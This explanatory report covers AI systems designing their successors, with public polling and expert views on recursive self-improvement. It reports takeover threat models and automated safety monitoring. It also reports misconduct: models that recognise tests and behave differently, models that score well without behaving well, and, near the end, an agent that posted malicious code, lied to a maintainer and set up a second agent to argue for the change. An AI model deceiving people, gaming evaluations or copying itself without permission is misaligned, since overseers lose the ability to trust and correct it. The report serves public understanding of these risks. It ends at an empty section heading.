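# AI Systems That Design and Build Their Own Successors: What the Public and Experts Fear, and Why

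## What it means for an AI system to build its successor

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one, and so on. Each new system is the successor of the one that helped to design, train or test it. For decades this was a thought experiment, because people did all the work of making AI. Today AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this trend could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and might never do so, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for. The company expected such a system to bring great benefits to science and health care, and also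 to raise the risk of people losing control of AI.

### The steps of making a model

A model is the part of an AI system that produces its answers. It is a computer program built around a very large collection of numbers. These numbers come from training rather than from a programmer's choices. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on examples from a huge supply, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the numbers slightly. The companies that train the most capable general models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

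Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, picking the next idea). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides AI research and development much more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The paper is named after a catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. The stages of the work overlap, and developers repeat them many times. Epoch AI decided against sorting its tasks by stage, partly because tasks like writing experiment code occur in every stage.

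Building a successor starts with ideas about what to change. A few are large, like the Transformer, the design underneath current frontier models. Anthropic points out that ideas of that size arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both kinds of progress take research judgment, which is skill in choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic illustrates this with how its own staff advance. A new employee hears that the export button is broken and repairs it, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter.

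Next, developers assemble the training data, which includes internet text, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, material that other models produce. They remove what is wrong or repetitive and decide how much of each kind to use. This requires judging what a model will learn from given material and devising problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics and coding, a model can attempt such problems and learn from whether it succeeds, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Learning this way is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment.

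Training code has to feed data to thousands of chips at once, adjust the model's numbers and save the results. Writing it takes programming skill and the patience to find bugs in more code than one person can keep in mind. Much of this work is now done by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor.

Since a full training run is very expensive, developers try most ideas on small models first. Even these trials use up compute, the computing power needed to train models, run them and do experiments. Like any experimental scientist, developers must set up fair comparisons and interpret noisy results. They also face a difficulty peculiar to AI, because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Cheap experiments may reveal little about the largest scale, but researchers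 can already make some predictions from very small ones.

The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. The model trains on most of the data, typically by predicting the next piece of text. According to Chan and colleagues, a run can take three months or more. Staff monitor it throughout, and Epoch AI lists their tasks as catching problems, fixing them and keeping large clusters of chips working. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. By testing one setting at a time, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days.

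A model fresh from pre-training can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on behaviour. They show it examples of good answers, score its attempts, and adjust its numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whoever does the scoring needs to recognise good behaviour and notice when a model has found a way to score well without behaving well. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers and users intend, and also the work of achieving this. Much of that work happens at this stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that AI systems already supply some of the scores used in this training. One model's scoring therefore helps to shape how the next one behaves.

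Developers test the resulting model before releasing it. Many tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real codebase and a bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Other tests check for dangerous abilities or signs of misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models are getting better at recognising a test and behaving differently during it, so these tests have to use situations that the model will mistake for real use.

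All this depends on chips, data centres and their electricity supply. Keeping existing machines in full use is largely a software job, but making new ones requires factories and construction crews and takes years.

Some of these abilities have been automated faster than others. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the obstacles. Two years later, Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about Claude, which could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them at choosing goals.

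### Three degrees of AI involvement

AI can assist people in this work, do most of it while people choose the directions and approve the results, or run the whole cycle alone. Pistillo and colleagues ask who does the work, who reviews it and who decides, which helps distinguish these three degrees of involvement. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI handles it from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Its ratings roughly correspond to the three degrees.

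| Degree | Who does the work | Who reviews it | Who decides | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists people | People, with AI speeding up parts | People | People | 1 to 2 |
| AI does most of the work | Mostly AI | AI first, then people for a selection | People | 3 to 4 |
| AI runs the cycle alone | AI | AI | AI | 5 |

In practice the boundaries are unclear, as review at Anthropic shows. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated safety monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. By that measure, safety review there has nearly passed to AI already. The figure excludes code review, which still takes engineers so much time that Anthropic calls it a bottleneck.

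Some decisions set direction, such as which questions to study and which experiments to run. Others give permission, such as for a costly training run, a model's release or looser monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the higher-level directions and that senior staff, such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees, still grant consequential permissions. The researchers expect AI to start taking over both kinds of decision soon.

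*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, separates the top two levels of its five-level scale by who sets the goals. At level 4, an AI system plans and carries out work by itself within objectives that people have defined, and at level 5 it also finds the objectives. The contributors placed their own tasks anywhere from level 2 to level 4, and AI had more autonomy in operations than in design. A single level for a whole company would hide this variation, because the same laboratory can let agents restart crashed jobs by themselves but use them only as assistants in designing the next model. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which applies a similar scale to scientific research in general, places most current practice at bounded assistance or at AI execution that people verify.

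Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research define the third degree as a complete handover, in which agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. If a developer had a model that could do all of this but left final approval to people, the handover would be incomplete. Anthropic's description of full recursive self-improvement is less strict about authority. In it, AI systems build their successors while people put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab", which would not count as a complete handover under Apollo Research's definition.

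In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" even more broadly, including for cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. So one expert can say that recursive self-improvement has begun and another that it is years away, even if they agree on all the facts.

### Successors, copies and machines

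People often run together three things that an AI system might do: build a better successor, copy itself, and build physical machines.

Self-copying means that an AI system makes and runs copies of itself. A model is a set of files, so copying it requires access to those files and computers to run them on, but no research. Each copy is as capable as the first. Developers routinely run many copies of their models. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The worry is that a system will copy itself without permission.

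Copies of an AI system matter to building its successor because together they can serve as a research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at AI research, with running costs similar to those of today's systems, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier developers now employ thousands. Any improvement in the successor would still have to come from the research those copies did.

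A better successor can come from software alone, through better data, methods or code on existing chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because developers can put an improved AI system to work on the next round almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A company could in principle hand the whole software cycle to AI while people still made every chip and robot.

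### Where the idea came from

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would make all later machines.

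Ord points out that the process repeats, a step Good left implicit. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. An "intelligence explosion", which now means self-improvement in which the rounds come faster and faster and AI soon far exceeds human ability, depends on this repetition, and the logic alone does not guarantee it. *Self-Improving AI* (J. Storrs Hall, 2007) gives a simple case. Suppose people can build an AI system that is their equal. That system could then build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either of them could go on improving without limit. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case recursive self-improvement could happen without an intelligence explosion.

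Good also set a higher threshold than is common in the present debate. His machine surpasses people at every intellectual task before it starts designing better machines. Chan and colleagues require only that AI systems match experts at AI research, which is a much narrower ability.

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good at length on two other points. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

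A generation later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, made the idea more concrete. In a mailing-list post titled *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term "seed AI" for a system that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create new infrastructure very fast with nanotechnology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought the most likely scenario was that a single system of this kind would improve extremely fast and end up with nearly absolute physical power over the world.

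Frontier developers instead build a successor by gathering data and compute and training again, with thousands of agents and a large human staff sharing the work. A modern model's abilities lie mostly in its trained numbers, which no one, including the model, can simply read and edit the way a programmer edits source code. Ord counts both routes as recursive self-improvement, whether the AI system improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. The developers' route is slower, since one main training run can take months, while a seed AI could in principle start its next redesign as soon as it finished the last.

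## What the public says about it

In the United States and Britain, clear majorities say in polls that they would ban AI that can improve itself. But pollsters seldom ask about this directly. They ask far more often about AI that is smarter than people, the pace of development and whether people will stay in control. Most answers to those questions are negative too, though respondents favour control and a slower pace over a permanent ban.

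### Polls on AI that improves itself

The most explicit American question comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. One statement in the survey opposed designing AI that can copy itself, "autonomously self-improve", control weapons of mass destruction or prevent people from shutting it down. Sixty-two percent of voters strongly agreed, 14% somewhat agreed, 18% were not sure, and 6% disagreed.

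In total, 76% were in favour, but they were responding to the whole list. Few people want AI to control weapons of mass destruction, so a voter with no firm view on self-improvement still had a good reason to agree. In the same survey, 83% agreed with a separate statement that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly. Something in the longer list may have made a few of them hesitate, but the figures cannot show what it was.

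The campaign group ControlAI, which presses for limits on the most powerful AI, had YouGov survey 2,344 adults in Britain online on 16 and 17 January 2025, asking about several AI abilities separately. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 63% supported prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve". Support was higher for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment (75%) and slightly lower for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than people (60%). The self-improvement result is the clearer of the two polls' findings because the question did not also cover weapons. However, it is almost two years old, and many respondents had probably not heard of the idea before.

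Both sponsors want restrictions, and sponsors usually have a say in how poll questions are worded. The questions also cover what an AI system can do, but not how much people supervise it. Someone who would ban AI from running the whole cycle of building a successor alone might still accept AI writing code for engineers who choose the direction and approve the results. Neither poll measures opinion on the second arrangement, which is much closer to how frontier developers work today.

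In a third, broader survey, the American polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults in November 2026 about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing and that 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted people to make all major decisions. The button would stop improvements made by human researchers as well as those made by AI, so the 58% includes people who object to much more than self-improvement.

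The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, attacked an earlier Blue Rose report in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It called the report a Democratic Party messaging document because the last slide showed that the firm was interested in which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". The complaint is not about the November survey, but it is a reason to check Blue Rose's numbers against other pollsters'.

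These results all come from the United States and Britain, two rich, English-speaking countries. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls from North America and Europe, found general support for careful management of AI, regulation and international governance. It also found only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often not much more trust in governments. Those findings are consistent with the American and British results, but none of these polls show how people in India, Brazil or Nigeria would answer a question about self-improving AI, so they do not support claims about "most people".

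### Smarter-than-human AI and the off switch

Building a successor takes a much narrower ability than superintelligence, but questions about superintelligence are the nearest that most polls come to the subject.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered American voters in late September 2026. The survey described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Blue Rose, another firm, also got 58% when it asked a different question.

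A year earlier, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published by the institute behind *AI Principles*, reported a survey of 2,000 adults. Sixty-four percent said that no one should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. In the announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, presented the 5% figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence. The 64% figure is a better measure of how many people would delay its development.

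In the pollster's own report, Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. At least a third must have supported both. The two policies conflict, strictly speaking, but many respondents seem to have treated both as ways of asking for more caution.

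Support is highest for keeping the ability to intervene. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Eighty-four percent said that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Eighty-two percent said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. A person could hold all three views and still let AI design its successors, provided the off switch worked.

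The parties differ little on these measures, with 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans backing the off switch. They differ more on how serious the risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats called them very serious, against 29% of Republicans. Older voters are also more worried. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Even so, 74% of the youngest group wanted the off switch.

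Opposition to superintelligence predates the current alarm over self-improvement. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% of British respondents in October 2023 wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, the same share that backed prohibiting smarter-than-human AI in the 2025 poll. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an early American poll by YouGov that had nearly the same result as the British ones.

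### Slow it or stop it

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said so, 27% thought the pace about right, and 8% found it too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A May poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Voters held similar views in 2023, when the AI Policy Institute's first poll found 72% in favour of slowing development and 8% in favour of speeding it up, according to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*.

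More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent said companies should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, also found that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped.

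These results partly support the claim that the public thinks AI building its successors is a bad idea. Automating AI research mainly speeds up AI development, so people who want slower development have reason to dislike it. But most of them would also let the technology continue, and many might accept some automation if its pace were controlled.

### How wording moves the result

The AI Policy Institute designed its June survey partly to find out how much opinion depends on the wording of the question. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%, when voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. The wording changed the size of the majority, but oversight led by at least five to two every time.

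Support for a ban was far less stable. When the institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. The standards included guardrails against AI evading human control, so voters could get much of the protection a ban is meant to provide without having one. The institute concluded that the 63% were mainly rejecting the lack of regulation. Similarly, it found that 57% would ban a local data centre that had no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban one that came with safeguards.

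The 21% is harder to reconcile with the 82% of the same voters who said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they show they can control it. The two proposals are similar. The difference is that the 82% agreed with a statement presented without an alternative, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements presented that way.

| Pollster | The choice people faced | Share for stopping, banning or waiting |
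|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Blue Rose Research, reported by Teslo | Whether to push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% |
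| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development, including slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |

The American poll asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement on self-improvement, the format that produces the highest levels of agreement. The 76% result therefore probably overstates how many voters would choose a flat prohibition over an alternative such as self-improvement under strict government supervision. A pollster could settle this by offering voters both options.

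Questions about human extinction show a similar spread. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In YouGov's March 2026 survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. People can be concerned about something that could potentially happen without thinking it likely.

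### The reasons people give

The polls on self-improving AI record people's positions but not their reasons, so the reasons have to come from polls about AI in general. Four come up repeatedly: people worry that humans may lose control of AI, that it may take jobs, and that others may use it to do harm, and they don't trust the companies building it.

When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, more chose misuse than loss of control: 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said autonomous AI agents. People can misuse AI whether or not it builds its successors, but faster progress would give stronger tools to those who want to do harm.

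Control ranks much higher when people rate their concerns one at a time. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the workforce. Slightly under half said so about competing with China, which is among the main arguments against slowing down AI development.

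Among more familiar harms, people worry most about jobs and privacy. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63% of voters said that AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation in the United States, but when asked about their own lives, 30% said it hurts and 26% said it helps. People also seem to fear more for the job market than for their own place in it. In Britain, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* found that 55% of workers were not worried about AI replacing them, yet only 28% of the public felt excited about new jobs that AI might create. The review of North American and European polls likewise found that most people did not expect to lose their own job to AI in the coming years, but generally thought unemployment was more likely to rise than fall.

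One exception is Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He said he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

Most Americans also distrust the companies building AI. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were doing it to gain more power for themselves. Trust matters for AI self-improvement because the public would mostly have to take a developer's word that people were still in charge of what its agents were building.

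Teslo links the fear of losing jobs to the fear of losing control. In the Blue Rose survey, 65% of respondents rejected a world without work and only 20% welcomed one. Teslo argues that people hold power partly through their labour and their place in institutions, and sense that they would lose it if AI did the work. This is a commentator's interpretation of the figures, not something the respondents said, but it would explain why so many reject a future that AI companies present as the reward for getting everything right.

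Many people have strong opinions about AI, but few voters treat it as a priority. In the poll that Jain reports, from May and June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but still ranked other issues higher. That may be changing, as 74% of respondents told the AI Policy Institute in June that AI would become a more important political issue. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

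### What people hope for

Many of the same people expect AI to do some good. In September, CBS News found optimism about scientific advances alongside the worry about jobs, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall. In the May poll, 71% believed AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 78% believed they were trying to replace workers. About half of adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to treat promoting innovation as highly important.

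The optimism about science suggests that the majorities who oppose self-improving AI are not rejecting AI itself. Still, pessimism about AI is more common than optimism. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

People combine hope with caution about AI in medicine. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both the AI and a human to read them, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI.

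## What AI researchers say about it

AI researchers who have thought about AI building its successors tend to share the public's unease, but they worry most that AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They disagree about when AI could take over the research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and what to do about it. Much of the recent evidence comes from long interviews, an invitation-only meeting and individual forecasts, which draw heavily on people who already take the idea seriously.

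### What 25 researchers fear

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse, since a system that gets better at everything also gets better at dangerous things. In 17 interviews, participants feared that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six participants worried that the first company or country to automate its research would gain a lead that no one else could close. Six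 worried that people, including AI researchers, would lose their jobs or their relevance.

Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. At least eleven people must therefore have had these doubts and still ranked the automation of AI research among the gravest risks.

The 80% figure covers only the study's 25 participants, so it does not show that 80% of AI researchers agree. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. It found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related work, and ten through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. People who publish on a subject, or are recommended by colleagues for having thought deeply about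 it, are more likely than others to think it important. Field and colleagues looked for people who would disagree, and they do not claim a consensus. One participant, a doctoral student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

### Companies and universities

The participants largely agreed on how automation would proceed. Seventeen described roughly the same progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said much the same. Two participants thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

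The researchers disagreed more about how serious the obstacles are. Those at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will transform a field, so it is hard even to measure whether a model is good at finding them. But one professor described AI research as a vast search through the choices that go into a model, and saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

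Participants offered several explanations for the split. People inside the companies had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Sceptics pointed out that companies also want to impress investors. At universities, decades of broken promises about AI had made scepticism the respectable attitude, and researchers who brought up an intelligence explosion risked looking like cranks. Some believers had also left universities for the companies, which widened the gap.

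Company researchers have an advantage in judging what AI can already do, because they use models that outsiders have not seen. Their advantage is smaller in judging whether improvements will keep getting harder to find, because no one has yet observed many generations of self-improving AI.

The gap may have narrowed since. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar where futurists talked about the intelligence explosion and academics, including him, were averse to such speculation. He writes that academics are still a little more cautious, but that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not manage soon. Views may also differ by country. Participants who knew Chinese AI research told Field and colleagues that doubts about an intelligence explosion were widespread there, and several Europeans described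 similar doubts at home. The study included few people from outside the United States, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Secrecy and red lines

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for their own use. Four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. Field and colleagues give a higher figure in their abstract, where 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for themselves. Participants' reasons for expecting this were mainly commercial. They thought releasing a model would help competitors, and serving customers would use compute that might be worth more in research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of compute could do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. Others thought companies would have to release their best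 models to earn enough revenue to satisfy investors.

If developers do keep these models to themselves, outsiders may not find out how far the automation has gone. This helps explain why participants were keener on transparency than on "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. The participants were divided on red lines. A former company researcher saw some merit in them, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", but even supporters saw problems. A vague limit such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, and a precise one such as a benchmark score may have little to do with the danger. A limit could also come too late to be useful, or so early that it blocks useful work. Verifying that every developer complied would be very difficult.

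As alternatives to fixed limits, participants most often proposed compulsory reporting on how much AI research a developer has automated, more outside scrutiny of models in internal use, and meaningful human oversight. According to the abstract, almost all favoured transparency measures. Only five clearly said they preferred these to fixed limits, though often without being asked. A person can want both, and some scientists have already agreed, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

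### A list of conditions that kept growing

In October 2026, a year after the interviews, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held an event at which recursive self-improvement was arguably the main topic. The organisers put Conitzer, an academic AI researcher and game theorist, in a working group meant to list specific, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with it. One person assigned to the group could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were sceptical too, but after they were assured that nobody had fixed the outcome in advance, they spent two sessions entering conditions in a spreadsheet.

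They ended up with many requirements. Some were fairly concrete, such as fixing cybersecurity weaknesses. Others were much more demanding, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity and the world. One, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

Part of the trouble was that "recursive self-improvement" had a loose meaning, and the group soon realised it had to define the term. One possible meaning was a process in which AI does everything except obtain more hardware and approve the next step. People might then approve steps they no longer understood because the AI argued that those steps were safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque computer system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer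 to a simple system in a familiar setting, people are unlikely to overrule a superhuman one.

Conitzer thinks the deeper reason was that members had different outcomes in mind. The process might fizzle out and produce only somewhat better AI. If it took off, he distinguishes three levels of what people imagined:

- **Supercharged AI.** It hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily than today's AI, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connections that already exist.
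- **AI that acts in the physical world.** It controls robots and the factories that make them, perhaps builds more factories and launches space probes, but still reasons in terms people can understand.
- **AI beyond human understanding.** It conceives of the world so differently that people could not give useful feedback on its decisions even if it asked for their views. Conitzer's comparison is with asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

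These outcomes call for different precautions. Someone who expects supercharged AI would naturally make better cybersecurity a condition. That would not reassure someone who expects AI to run its own factories, who would want limits on what AI may build and where it may go. Such limits would be little comfort to anyone who expects AI beyond human understanding, because people could not tell whether the AI was following them. They would need good reason beforehand to trust its aims. If members each proposed a sensible precaution for the future they had in mind, the list would therefore be long and have no obvious end.

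Conitzer does not know how to show that one level is more likely than another, and is unsure whether anyone has thought about it much. He notes that in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic seems to expect something less than the most extreme level, and perhaps less than robot factories. Knowing which level is likely would be less pressing if a safeguard worked at every level. The popular proposal for such a safeguard is to have AI do the alignment research, but Conitzer calls relying on that a "Hail Mary". He would want a clear way of thinking about what would happen before going ahead.

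The group's scepticism is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, since a safety organisation hosted the event and attendees generally disliked the idea of recursive self-improvement. Their failure to agree on a short list of conditions is more informative, because if people with similar worries cannot agree, a wider group that includes the developers will probably find it even harder.

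### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

Some of the bleakest warnings came the next month from two of the field's best-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto by Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

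Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as people do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

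In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast episode published on 16 November, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the coming year. Christiano, who said he was speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of a takeover closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down.

Christiano thinks that during a rapid intelligence explosion, people would quite likely reach a point where they could not control the systems they were producing. Slowing down at that stage would be risky, because others might steal the models or methods and carry on. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better, which he expects to take months at least. He admitted that this view is not widely held (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board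 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Hinton told the Toronto audience that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He likened people supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, as Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

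Christiano illustrated the problem with a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task, then lied to the project's maintainer. It also set up a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the change was reasonable. The case is good evidence that an agent can deceive people to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence for any particular probability of takeover. Christiano's percentages remain one expert's judgement.

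### When AI could replace the researchers

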